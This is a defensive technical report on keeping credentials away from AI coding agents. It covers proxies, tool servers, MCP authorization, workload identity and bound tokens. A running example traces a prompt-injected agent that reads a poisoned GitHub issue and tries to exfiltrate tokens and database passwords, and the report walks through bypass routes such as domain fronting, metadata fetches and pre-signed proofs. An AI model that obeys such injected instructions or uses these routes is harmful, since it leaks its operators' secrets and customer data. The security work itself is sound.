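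*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compares ordinary key storage with a broker, a local program that checks each requested action and then makes the authenticated request itself. When scripted prompts tried to obtain an API key, it leaked in every trial of the two setups that gave it directly to the agent, and in none with the broker. The study also tested misuse, but unauthorised requests failed in all three setups, so those tests don't show whether the broker helps prevent it.

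### Settings that undo the protection

Many proxies let an operator store a credential without saying which hosts may receive it. Daytona's proxy then inserts the real value in requests to any host. An injected agent only has to send the placeholder to the attacker in a request header. The proxy replaces it with the real key on the way, so the attacker gets the key even though it was never in the sandbox.

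Claude Code is more restrictive. If a masked credential has no list of hosts, its proxy inserts the credential for every domain on the user's allowlist. A user who masks an npm token and allows ten domains therefore lets the proxy send the token to all ten, although only npm needs it. If the allowlist includes a domain where outsiders can run their own servers, an attacker could collect the token there.

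Claude Code's documented defaults vary in how safely they fail:

| Situation | What Claude Code does by default | What a command can read |
|---|---|---|
| The user hasn't listed the credential | Nothing, because it has no built-in list | The real credential |
| The user masks a credential but hasn't turned on TLS termination | Sends the placeholder to the service, so the login fails | The placeholder |
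| A masked credential has no host list | Inserts it for every domain on the allowlist | The placeholder |
| The user masks a folder, or a file larger than 8 MiB | Blocks access to it | Nothing |
| The user masks a file on macOS | Blocks access to it | Nothing |
| A pattern for finding the secret in a file matches nothing | Gives a warning and leaves the file as it is | The real credential |
| A command runs outside the sandbox | Doesn't apply masking | The real credential |

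Claude Code uses a pattern to find the secret part of a file, so that programs can still read the rest. If the pattern contains a mistake, or a tool starts saving its token in a different format, the pattern won't match. By default on Linux, sandboxed commands can then read the real file. This default suits a credential that may be absent, since an empty file contains no secret. For any secret the pattern might miss, Anthropic recommends the stricter setting, which blocks the file when the pattern finds no match.

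The last row covers commands that users exempt from the sandbox because they don't work in it. The file-reading tool and local MCP servers have the same gap. GitHub's command-line tool, for example, may fail in the sandbox on macOS because it can't verify certificates. Anthropic suggests exempting it, which gives it access to the user's stored credentials. A developer who masks a GitHub token and then exempts this tool makes the token available to the agent again.

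Claude Code ignores mask entries in a project's own settings files and accepts them only from the user or an administrator. A mask entry tells the proxy where to send a real credential, so a malicious repository could otherwise use one to send the credential to the repository's author. A project can still add a rule that blocks a credential completely, since that only reduces access.

By default, Hermes doesn't start the sandbox if the proxy isn't running. An operator can turn off this check, but doing so is risky. If the proxy is down, Hermes then logs a warning and starts the sandbox with the real credentials inside. This keeps the agent working during an outage, but removes the protection when the operator may not be watching.

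### Certificates and programs that avoid the proxy

TLS termination works only if every program in the sandbox trusts the proxy's CA, and programs look for trusted CAs in different places. Nous Research sets separate variables for curl, Node.js, Python's requests library and programs that use OpenSSL. If a program looks somewhere else, it rejects the proxy's certificate and its requests fail.

The CA's private key needs protection too. Anyone who steals it and can redirect the sandbox's traffic can impersonate any website to the programs inside. Nous Research's CA lasts ten years and has to be replaced manually. Vercel and Cloudflare create a separate CA for each sandbox, so a stolen key would expose only that sandbox. Claude Code can also generate a new CA for each session.

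Some programs use certificate pinning. They accept only a particular certificate, so they reject the proxy's certificate even when the sandbox trusts the CA. The small open-source project *sproxy (secure proxy)* lets the operator exempt the hosts these programs connect to, but its proxy then can't read the traffic or insert a credential. A pinned program that has to log in therefore needs the real credential inside the sandbox.

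Other programs never contact the proxy because they ignore the variables that direct them to it. Node.js's standard function for web requests, `fetch()`, ignores these variables by default, though version 24 and later have a setting that changes this. Vercel redirects connections at the network level on the host machine, which works even for programs that ignore the variables. Claude Code's sandbox instead blocks direct connections, so a program that ignores the proxy can't send data out, but its legitimate requests fail too.

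### Databases, SSH and other traffic that isn't HTTP

Adding the credential to each request doesn't work for most database logins, even if the driver's traffic reaches the proxy. PostgreSQL, for example, commonly uses a login method called SCRAM, in which the server sends a random value and the driver combines it with the password to calculate a proof that it has the password. The driver sends only this proof, not the password. If the driver has a placeholder instead of the password, it calculates the proof from the placeholder, and the proxy can't find the placeholder in the traffic to replace it.

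Claude Code can mask the password inside a DATABASE_URL, the variable where many projects keep a database's address and login. The rest of the URL stays readable, but an ordinary PostgreSQL driver can't log in with the masked URL.

The sproxy project works around this by handling the database's own protocol. It runs a local endpoint that looks like a PostgreSQL server. The agent's program logs in there with a temporary token, and sproxy opens a separate connection to the real database with the real password. The operator sets the database's address in advance, so the agent can't redirect the password to another server. This approach needs separate software for each database protocol, whereas one web proxy can serve thousands of APIs.

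SSH has a similar problem. On Linux, Claude Code can pass Git's SSH traffic through its proxy to an allowed host, but the proxy only relays it, so Git still has to sign the login with a private key. That key is usually in a file that commands in the sandbox can read, so an injected agent could copy it. On macOS the connection fails. Anthropic suggests switching the repository to HTTPS, which uses a token that a proxy can keep outside the sandbox. The broker that Jin and colleagues built holds the SSH key and runs approved remote commands for the agent, but existing tools have to be adapted to it.

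### Delay and a proxy that reads everything

Sending each request through a broker adds a delay, but the measured delays are small. Jin and colleagues timed 500 web requests to a server on the same machine. The median time rose from 0.160 milliseconds without the broker to 0.309 with it. For 500 SSH commands, the median rose from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. These figures probably understate the delay an egress proxy would add, because the broker doesn't intercept TLS.

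A closer comparison is the relay for AI model requests that Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. It terminates TLS and runs inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. The relay added about six milliseconds per request, which would add 1.2 seconds for an agent that makes 200 requests in two hours. Cloudflare calls its own proxy's delay extremely small but gives no measurement. Distance could matter more than processing time, so Infisical, which sells a secrets manager and an agent proxy, recommends keeping the proxy on the same network as the agents.

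A more serious drawback is that the proxy can read everything it decrypts. Xie and colleagues studied API routers, services that pass an agent's requests on to different model providers. A router terminates TLS, so whoever controls it can read prompts, files and credentials. They can also rewrite the model's tool calls to make the agent run a command the model did not generate. Whoever controls an egress proxy that handles the agent's model traffic has the same access. A proxy that handles only other services can still read all the data the agent exchanges with them.

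The proxy also stores credentials that would otherwise be spread across many sandboxes, which makes it a better target. Infisical therefore recommends running it on a separate machine that only the agents' machines can contact. When the proxy runs on the developer's computer, as with Hermes, another program running as the same user may be able to read the credentials from the proxy's memory.

Operators can reduce the exposure by decrypting less. Vercel's proxy reads the hostname at the start of every encrypted connection but decrypts only the connections for which the operator has written a rule. It can't read the others, which allows domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host when it opens the connection and a different host inside the encrypted request. If both hosts use the same hosting network, the network may deliver the request to the one that isn't on the allowlist.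 Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy has this weakness by default because it doesn't decrypt traffic. Decrypting everything would let a proxy compare the two names, but it could also read all the data the sandbox sends and receives through it.

For most companies that run their own agents, I would not expect the exposure to outweigh the benefit.

### The running example with a proxy

Suppose the company in the running example gives its GitHub token to a proxy, which may add it only to requests to github.com and api.github.com. The sandbox holds a placeholder instead. At minute 30, the agent reads the poisoned issue and tries to send the placeholder to the attacker. The proxy refuses the connection, and the placeholder would be useless to the attacker anyway, so the company has no stolen token to revoke. However, the agent can still use the token for the attacker until the session ends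 at minute 120, because the proxy adds it to any request to GitHub.

The production database password is harder to protect. If the company leaves it in the .env file, the agent can still read it. The proxy stops the agent from sending the password directly to the attacker, but the agent could post it in a public GitHub comment, since GitHub is on the allowlist. A database proxy such as sproxy would keep the password out of the sandbox, as long as the company also removes it from the .env file.

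The table assumes that the attacker finds a leaked password by minute 35 and that the database accepts connections from the internet.

| Credential | What the sandbox holds | How long a stolen copy works for the attacker | How long the attacker can misuse it through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token in the web proxy | Placeholder | Never | Up to 90 minutes |
| Static database password in .env | Real password | 71 hours 55 minutes | Up to 90 minutes |
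| One 60-minute database lease in .env | Real password | 25 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Database password in a database proxy | Temporary token for the local endpoint | Never, if outsiders can't reach the endpoint | Up to 90 minutes |

Adding a web proxy therefore prevents the theft of one credential but leaves the more damaging one, the database password, in the sandbox. If the company can't run a database proxy, the best protection for that password is a short lease with narrow permissions.

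## Leaving the credential with the tool server

Another way to protect the database password is to stop the agent from connecting to the database. Instead, the agent calls a tool, such as `get_order`, with an order number. A separate program, the tool server, holds the password or fetches one from a vault. It logs in, runs a query that its programmers wrote, and returns the order. The sandbox needs neither a password nor a placeholder. The server uses an ordinary database driver, so it can use login methods that a web proxy can't handle.

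### Actions instead of requests

A tool server composes the request itself, after the agent picks an action from a fixed list and fills in the arguments. With an egress proxy, the agent composes the whole request and the proxy decides whether to add a credential. Anthropic lists two advantages of the tool server: the agent sees only the tool, and nobody has to decrypt the agent's traffic, because the service outside the sandbox opens its own encrypted connection. A company can also combine the two methods. In Anthropic's example, a Git tool server forwards the agent's commands to a proxy that adds the login.

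The difference matters most when a request's web address reveals little about what the request does. haulos.pages.dev's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes a GitHub token that its owner had limited to two repositories. Claude still created an issue in a third, because GitHub lets any logged-in user open issues in any public repository. It used GitHub's GraphQL interface, where every request goes to the same address and the action is in the body. The proxy couldn't tell from the address whether a request was legitimate, so an injected agent could have published stolen data in such an issue. A `create_issue` tool with the repository's name fixed in its code would not have let the agent choose the repository.

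### Querying a database on a user's behalf

A tool server often serves many users. *Why MCP security is different* points out that a tool request to an MCP server doesn't by itself identify the user it came from. If the server uses one powerful database account for everyone, an employee who is only allowed to read records could have the agent delete them.

HashiCorp's published pattern, by Lynch and Panchal, solves this by passing the user's identity along in signed tokens. In their example, an employee called Bob asks an agent to list a company's products:

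1. Bob logs in through Microsoft Entra. The web application receives a token with his username and groups, and passes it to the agent's program.
2. The program sends Bob's token to Entra, together with its own identifier and secret, and requests a new token on Bob's behalf.
3. Entra returns a token that names Bob as the user, the agent as the program acting for him, and the MCP server as the audience, meaning the service the token is for.
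4. The program calls the MCP server with this token. The server validates it and uses it to log in to Vault.
5. Vault checks the audience and the agent's identifier, and chooses a policy from Bob's groups. The server then obtains a short-lived database username and password.
6. The server runs the query and returns only the result to the agent.

Each program also records the same correlation identifier, so an investigator can trace a database login back to Bob's question. Vault logs the password and username only as hashes, so an attacker can't read them from the log.

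Exchanging a token doesn't necessarily narrow its permissions. In the published sample, the agent requests permission to read products, but the token it receives also permits listing, writing and deleting them. The tool server and the Vault policy have to impose any tighter limit.

The sample token lasts about 85 minutes, and Vault accepts it as a login. Anyone who copied it from the agent's program could therefore request a database password without going through the tool server, if they could connect to Vault. A firewall that lets only the tool server connect to Vault would prevent this. For a coding agent that can run shell commands, the company should also keep the token outside the sandbox.

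### Why Anthropic took credentials out of the container

Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, runs customers' agents on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version put the session record, the sandbox, and the harness in one container. The harness is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls.

This design had other problems besides exposing credentials. When a container failed, the session was lost. To investigate a stuck session, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. The credentials were exposed because the code Claude wrote ran next to them, so an attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its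 own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions but decided that this relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, which becomes less safe as models improve. So it moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens beyond the sandbox's reach. The harness now treats the container like any other tool, sending it a command and receiving text back.

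For MCP tools, customers store their tokens in a vault that Anthropic runs. When Claude calls a tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential and makes the call, so even the harness never has it. Each credential is tied to one MCP server's web address, and customers can replace a stored secret but not read it back, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. OpenAI's hosted agents work similarly, with OpenAI itself logging in to the MCP server.

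Pluto Security (2026) inspected Managed Agents from inside a sandbox in April and judged the vault to be the product's strongest protection, because the secrets stored there never enter the sandbox. The vault does not protect a key that a customer puts in an environment variable, a mounted file or the system prompt.

Anthropic reported that the redesign cut the median time to the first token of Claude's response by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. The speedup came from no longer making every session wait for a container to start and copy the code repository, even if Claude never ran a command. Claude now starts work immediately, and sessions that don't need a container never start one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists this gain separately from the security benefit. The figures don't measure the delay added by credential isolation, because the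 first token normally arrives before Claude calls any tool through the credential proxy.

### Can the sandbox read the Git token?

Managed Agents handles Git separately because developers expect to run ordinary Git commands inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's April article, it uses a repository's token to copy the code when the sandbox starts, then configures the local Git remote, the saved address that Git pushes to and pulls from, to use the token.

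That wording is ambiguous. Git can store a token as part of the remote's address, in a file that any command in the sandbox can read. An engineer's review, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, describes the token as embedded in the remote but concludes that sandbox code cannot access it. These claims conflict if the address contains the real token.

Later documentation describes a safer design. According to *Managed Agents — Environments & Resources*, which appears to be part of the reference material Anthropic supplies with Claude Code, the token never enters the container. Git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's June article likewise describes keeping GitHub tokens in a separate vault. The current user guide, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, is less explicit. It states that the token is for copying and pushing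 code and that the API doesn't return it. On this evidence, sandbox code shouldn't be able to read the token. A customer can check by printing the remote's address and Git's settings during a session.

E2B offers a riskier option, a function called `dangerouslyAuthenticate` that saves Git credentials inside the sandbox. E2B's *Git integration* warns that any process or agent there can read them.

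### Why a tool server must not forward its client's token

The MCP specification forbids a tool server from avoiding credential storage by accepting a token from the agent's program and forwarding it to the outside service. The current version is dated 28 July 2026, as WorkOS (2026) confirmed in September. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

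If a GitHub tool server forwarded whatever token it received, the agent's program would have to hold a token that GitHub accepts. An injected command that read the token could call GitHub directly and bypass every limit in the tool server's code, so the company would lose the main benefit of having a tool server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives further reasons. GitHub's logs could attribute the requests to the wrong program, which would make a theft harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. Someone with a stolen token could also take data through a tool server that passes tokens on without checking them.

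Lynch and Panchal's design follows the rule for the database, which receives a separate username and password, but the MCP server sends Vault the same token it received from the agent's program. If Vault counts as another service, a strict reading of the rule forbids this, even though the operator has configured Vault to accept the token. The server could instead exchange the token for one issued for Vault. If Vault accepted only tokens issued for it, a copy of the agent's token would no longer be enough to log in to Vault.

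The specification doesn't prescribe how a server should obtain its separate token. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) says companies are improvising this step and cites an open request to add token exchange to the protocol. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is also optional, and servers that communicate with a local program through its standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead of following these rules.

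### How a tool server can still leak a credential

A tool that accepts any web address can leak the credential, just as a proxy without a list of permitted hosts can. If a `fetch_page` tool adds the company's API key to every request, an injected agent can leak the key just by calling the tool with the attacker's address. Programmers can prevent this by hard-coding the destination.

A tool that adds no credential can still leak one if its server runs on a cloud machine, because the agent can have the tool fetch the metadata address and return a token for the server's own role. The Model Context Protocol guidance covers a related attack, in which a malicious server supplies internal addresses during login and the agent's program fetches them. It recommends blocking private addresses, checking redirects and using an egress proxy. It also advises against writing the address checks by hand, because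 such checks often miss addresses that attackers write in octal or hexadecimal.

A `run_query` tool that accepts any SQL keeps the password hidden but lets the agent do everything the database account permits. If one of the tables stores customers' API keys, the agent can read those too. Prewritten queries avoid this, and a database account with narrow permissions limits the damage where prewritten queries aren't practical.

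Credentials can also leak in error messages. When a login fails, a program may report the full database address, including the password. If the tool server passes that message on, the password enters the model's context. The server should log the details privately and return a generic error.

Some services return new credentials in their normal responses. Anthropic warns that if a program in the sandbox uses a secret from the vault to obtain a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. It recommends obtaining the token outside the sandbox and storing it in the vault.

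Local MCP servers often do little to separate the agent from the credential. A developer typically puts an API key in a configuration file, and the coding agent's program starts the server with that key in an environment variable. The server runs with the developer's full access, and the agent's shell commands can read the key in either place unless a sandbox restricts them. Protecting the key requires running the server under another user account, in its own container or on another machine.

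The company also has to trust whoever runs the server. If a developer connects a GitHub account to a malicious server, the server's operator can access the account without prompt injection. The operator can also attack the agent by putting instructions in the tool descriptions that the model reads. *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can change these descriptions at any time, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an update. Tokens issued for a single server limit the damage, because a malicious server can't use them elsewhere.

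A legitimate tool server can also give an attacker access if its login process is poorly designed. Some servers use a single client identifier with an outside service for all their users. After a user approves access once, the service may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the approval screen next time. An attacker can then register a program with the tool server and send the user a link that starts a new login. The browser sends the cookie, the service skips the approval screen, and the tool server sends an authorization code to the attacker. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the outside service as that user. To prevent this, the MCP guidance requires the tool server to get the user's approval for each new program before starting the login.

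### What a tool server costs

Somebody has to write and maintain a tool for each service, and an agent can do only what those tools allow. According to *Managed Agents — Tools & Skills*, Managed Agents customers at launch couldn't log in to command-line clients such as those of AWS, Google Cloud or Stripe inside the sandbox, so they had to find an MCP server for the service or write a custom tool. A custom tool runs in the customer's own application, so that application has to check every input an injected agent might send.

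Using a ready-made server can mean managing another credential. For example, an ordinary Notion API token doesn't work with Notion's MCP server. In Managed Agents, a GitHub user needs one credential to push code through the Git proxy and another to open a pull request through GitHub's MCP server.

In June 2026, Anthropic added placeholders that its network replaces with real keys, so many command-line clients now work in the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that Notion uses its command-line client alongside its MCP tools because the client lets agents upload files. Anthropic now offers both methods, which suggests that tools alone were too restrictive for some customers.

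A tool server is also an attractive target, since it may hold or be able to fetch every user's credentials. In Managed Agents, anyone with a developer role in a workspace can attach the workspace's vaults to a new session. They can't read the stored secrets, but they can start an agent that uses them. A thief with the workspace's API key may be able to do the same. A company can limit this risk by keeping its most sensitive credentials in a separate workspace, or on a separate tool server if it runs its own.

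### The running example with a tool server

Suppose the company in the running example moves the production database password from the .env file to a tool server on another machine. The agent gets one tool that describes the structure of a table and another, `get_order`, that returns a single order. The database accepts connections only from the company's private network. If the agent runs on a hosted service, it needs a way to reach the tool server. Another announcement headed *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes tunnels that connect Anthropic's agents to MCP servers inside a private network.

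At minute 30, the agent reads the poisoned issue and searches for credentials, but the database password isn't in the sandbox. The agent can still call `get_order` for the attacker until minute 120. If each order is 2 kilobytes and the server allows 60 calls a minute, the agent can collect 5,400 orders, or about 11 megabytes, which is roughly 0.5% of the 2-gigabyte database.

The table compares this setup with weaker ones. In every row, the database is assumed to accept connections from the internet, as in the earlier examples, so that the table shows the harm a leaked password can do.

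| Setup | How long a stolen password works for the attacker | What the agent can do for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote server with `get_order` | Never | Read up to 5,400 orders |
| Remote server with `run_query` | Never | Run any query the database account permits |
| Remote server with `get_order`, but an error message reveals a 60-minute lease | 25 minutes | Read up to 5,400 orders through the tool |
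| Local server with a static password that the agent's commands can read | 71 hours 55 minutes | Log in and do anything the account permits |

The first setup works only if the task requires just table structures and single orders. If the developer asks why a complicated report is slow, the agent may need to run queries that nobody wrote in advance. The company could then offer `run_query` on a copy of the database with invented customers, and allow access to production only through the narrow tools. The GitHub token can stay in the egress proxy, since the agent still needs ordinary Git commands to push its code.

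## The token the sandbox still holds, and tying it to its holder

With a proxy and a tool server, the sandbox holds neither the GitHub token nor the database password. But both servers still have to check that a request comes from the company's agent. Otherwise, anyone who could connect to them could use those credentials through them. To pass this check, the sandbox often sends another token, which the agent's commands can read.

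### Proving which sandbox is asking

A workload (a running program, container or machine) uses a bootstrap credential to prove its identity to a vault or proxy. The company can't store that credential in the same vault, because the workload would need another one to fetch it.

The tool Varlock gives agent sandboxes only placeholders for API keys, but it also puts a token for its proxy in an environment variable. This keeps the token out of process lists and command logs, but a prompt-injected agent can still print it. Holding the token is better than holding the real keys because, as Chalk's *Workload Identity Federation* explains for a similar gateway, an agent can leak its temporary token without exposing the real credential. But unless the gateway checks more than the token, a thief can send requests through it until the token expires. A stolen vault login can be worse, since the thief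 can use it to request new leases.

Workload identity removes the need to plant a first secret. The platform that starts a workload already knows which workload it is, so it can issue a short-lived signed statement that other services verify with the platform's public key. E2B is testing a version in private beta:

1. When creating a sandbox, the operator defines a token and its audience, such as AWS.
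2. When the sandbox sends a request that matches the operator's rule, E2B's proxy creates a new token and adds it to the request. The sandbox never receives the token.
3. The token names the customer's project and this particular run of the sandbox, in a standard format called SPIFFE.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, the audience, the expiry and the project. The project check is essential because E2B signs tokens for all its customers.
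5. The service can then exchange the token for a temporary credential of its own.

The temporary keys that AWS issues in this exchange stay valid after the E2B token expires, and even after the sandbox shuts down. If the operator's code passes those keys to the sandbox, the agent again has credentials it can leak.

E2B's proxy also has to identify which sandbox sent each request. In Cloudflare's design, the proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox and identifies each container by its ID. The operator's code can then choose a credential for that container, and the sandbox holds no token that could be stolen. This is the cleanest solution, but it requires one operator to control the machine, its network and the proxy.

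Workload identity doesn't distinguish between the developer's commands and an attacker's, since both run in the same sandbox.

### The egress token in Managed Agents

In April 2026, Pluto Security examined a Claude Managed Agents sandbox whose secrets were kept in a vault. The sandbox still held a token for the egress proxy, stored in ten environment variables that any process could read. Programs logged in to the proxy with the container's identifier as the username and this token as the password.

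The token was a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed format that anyone can decode but only the issuer can create. It was issued at Unix time 1775915748 and set to expire at 1775930148, which is 14,400 seconds, or four hours, later.

The token also contained identifiers for the customer's organisation and session, and the list of hosts that the sandbox could contact. Pluto had allowed only api.github.com, but Anthropic had added six more hosts, including the error-reporting service sentry.io and a test version of its own API. With the list, an injected agent can find open hosts without trial and error, which would produce failed requests that might raise an alarm. Pluto suggests replacing the token with a random string, which would reveal nothing.

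Pluto then tried the token from another container, and the proxy refused it with a 403 error. This was surprising because the token's `enforce_container_binding` setting was "false". Pluto infers that the proxy compares the connection's network address with the container's identifier, and that the setting controls a stricter check that Anthropic hadn't switched on. The refusal is good evidence that a copied token was useless in a different container, but it doesn't show how the check works or whether an attacker who could imitate the original container's address would pass it.

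The binding protects against theft only. A hijacked agent in the right container can use the token as it is.

### DPoP: a new signature for each request

A service can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token doesn't work without the key. One standard for this is RFC 9449, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. It works like this:

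1. The program creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It requests an access token and attaches a proof, which is a short message signed with the private key. The proof includes the public key.
3. The authorization server issues a token tied to that public key, for example by including the key's fingerprint in it.
4. For every request to a service, the program signs a new proof. This one covers the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
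5. The service checks that the proof matches the request and the token, that it is recent, and that its key is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, the service refuses the request.

A thief with only the token can't complete step 4. If the thief also finds a proof, perhaps in a log, they can reuse it for the same method and address while it is fresh, which should last only seconds or minutes. A service can prevent this by remembering the identifiers it has seen, though that is difficult when several servers share the work.

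The proof doesn't cover the request body. GitHub's GraphQL interface puts the action in the body, so a thief with a fresh, unused proof could attach it to a different action.

DPoP can't protect a token like the one Pluto found, because the standard forbids using DPoP to log in to a proxy. It suits tokens for vaults, tool servers and ordinary APIs.

### Certificate-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) ties the token to the connection instead. It builds on mutual TLS, in which both the program and the server present a certificate.

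1. The program connects to the authorization server, presents its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key.
2. The server issues a token tied to the certificate's fingerprint.
3. The program connects to the service with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The service compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, it returns a 401 error, even though the token is genuine.

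A thief who has only the token gets the 401 error. Logs also contain no separate proof for the thief to find, because the program proves that it holds the key while setting up each connection.

Certificate-bound tokens work badly with an egress proxy that decrypts traffic. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, so the service receives the proxy's certificate or none at all. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a design that combines mutual TLS and DPoP for this reason. The agent connects to a gateway over mutual TLS. The gateway then supplies a DPoP proof for the connection to Google's own services, and the proof passes through as part of the request. Google manages the DPoP key pair.

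### A signing key can be copied too

These protections assume that the thief gets the token without the key. That is realistic when a token leaks through a server log, but much less so when an attacker controls an agent that can run commands. If the key is in a file beside the token, the agent can send out both.

Google's Cloud Run service, which can host agents, keeps the certificate and its private key as files in the agent's container, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*. Google Cloud also states that bound tokens can't be replayed outside their trusted environment, which is true if a thief has only the token. If an injected agent can also read and leak these files, the thief can present the right certificate from another computer, unless Google also checks where the connection comes from. The certificates last 24 hours, which limits how long a copied key is useful.

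A company can prevent the key from being copied by keeping it in a hardware module or a separate process that signs on request and never reveals it. But a hijacked agent can still ask for signatures. Fett and colleagues warn that hostile code can obtain new proofs as long as the program is running and send them, with the token, to the attacker's computer.

An injected agent can even collect proofs for later, because the program chooses the time in each one. It could request a thousand proofs dated over the next few hours. Fett and colleagues compare this to a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's controls. The proofs stop working when the token expires, because each one contains that token's fingerprint. A service can impose a tighter limit by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service supplies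 and changes regularly, so the agent can't prepare proofs for nonces that don't exist yet.

Hostile code may also be able to start a new login and tie the resulting token to the attacker's own key. The attacker can then use that token without further help from the agent. To prevent this, the platform should choose the key and refuse to issue tokens tied to any other.

The process that holds the key can avoid giving the sandbox any proofs by sending the request itself and returning only the answer. The sandbox then no longer needs the token either, and the process does the same job as an egress proxy or tool server. The process still has to recognise the sandbox, and checking the container or machine is a better way to do that than relying on another key in a file.

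### Limits on audience and session

An audience limit restricts where a token works. On Cloud Run, an agent requests an identity token for the web address of the agent it is calling. By default the token isn't tied to a certificate, so a thief can use it from another computer, but only at that one address. The Model Context Protocol requires audience limits and recommends short-lived tokens. Fett and colleagues argue that audience limits have proved too cumbersome for many companies, and that tying tokens to a key is a simpler way to stop a malicious service from reusing the tokens it receives.

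A session limit ties a token to one task. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a separate token for each session, with narrower permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login. A proxy also blocks requests to Anthropic's API that don't carry the session's token, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection can't use an attacker's key to upload files to the attacker's account.

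*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record of which person approved an agent's task. Each record names a session, and the recipient rejects it in any other session. A stolen record is useful only within the original session, although by default it remains valid for 24 hours. This protection fails if the recipient relies on the caller to supply the session identifier, because the record isn't encrypted and a thief can copy the identifier from it. Dalugoda assumes that the parties have already agreed on the identifier over a secure channel.

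### A proposal for a credential wallet

In September 2026, Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs proposed a design that combines several of these limits (*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*). It keeps the agent's keys in a wallet, a separate process that the model can contact only through a fixed set of messages.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to plan a trip to Paris for at most $5,000. The user signs a token that names the coordinator and includes the budget. The coordinator gives a flight agent a narrower token, which lets that agent put tickets worth up to $1,500 on hold but not pay for them. A service can check that a token belongs to the agent presenting it by asking the agent to sign a random string. The service also checks that each token in the chain only narrows the permissions of the one before it.

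The researchers write that a secure module of this kind can make it impossible to leak keys through the model's context. The signed credentials that the wallet produces could still pass through the context, so they suggest that the wallet send these directly to the service and report to the agent only whether the check succeeded. They also recommend identical refusal messages, so that an attacker can't work out the wallet's rules by trying different requests.

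Two proposed ways to make revocation practical are to issue tokens that last about five minutes or to check the whole chain each time a service receives a token, but both add delay.

The design is sensible, but the paper reports no deployment, attack tests or measurements. The design also depends on airlines, hotels and banks accepting a new kind of token. A hijacked flight agent could still place holds on the wrong tickets within its budget.

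### What bound tokens cost

Few outside services accept bound tokens. On Google's platform, agents use certificate-bound tokens for Google's own services but need API keys or ordinary OAuth tokens for most external tools. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on bearer tokens. Dalugoda cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

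Workload identity is more widely supported, but still unevenly. Instead of storing an API key, a program on Google Cloud can log in to the Claude API with a Google identity token that lasts about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud*. Cloudflare warns that many other services don't accept such tokens directly, so a platform has to build its own service to exchange them.

A service that has never been updated for DPoP will probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token and ignore the key. A company that has updated only some of its services may therefore believe a stolen token is useless when an old service would still accept it.

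Tying tokens to keys also means that somebody has to manage the keys. When a program gets a new certificate, tokens tied to the old one stop working and the program has to request replacements. With DPoP, a program should sign a new proof for every request, even when it retries a failed one. A service that requires nonces sometimes refuses a request in order to supply a new nonce.

Restarting or moving a workload can break the binding. A token tied to one container won't work in the container that replaces it, so the platform has to issue another. Deleting and redeploying an agent on Google's platform gives it a new identity, even if its name and code are unchanged. An administrator then has to grant its permissions again and remove the old grants by hand. Google also lets operators turn off its binding checks with one environment variable if agents need to share tokens, but this makes a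 stolen token usable again.

### The running example with a token for the tool server

Suppose the sandbox in the running example holds a token for the tool server that offers `get_order`. The token lasts four hours, like the one Pluto found, and nobody revokes it when the session ends. The tool server accepts connections from the internet.

At minute 30, the injected agent sends the token to the attacker. If it is a bearer token, the attacker can call `get_order` from their own computer from minute 35 to minute 240. At 60 calls a minute, that is up to 12,300 orders, compared with 5,400 if the attacker can work only through the agent. Revoking the token at minute 120 would cut the 12,300 to 5,100.

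The table shows how long the attacker can use the token from their own computer.

| Type of token | With the token alone | With the key as well, or signatures from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | 3 hours 25 minutes | No key needed |
| DPoP, key in a file in the sandbox | Never | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| DPoP, key outside, no nonces | Never | 3 hours 25 minutes, with proofs signed in advance |
| DPoP, key outside, frequently changed nonces | Never | About 85 minutes, while the agent keeps sending proofs |
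| Certificate-bound, key in a file in the sandbox | Never | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| Tied to the container by the network | Never | No key to take |

In every row, the hijacked agent can still call `get_order` for the attacker until minute 120. The simplest improvement for this company is to have the tool server accept the token only from the agent's container, and to revoke the token when the session ends.

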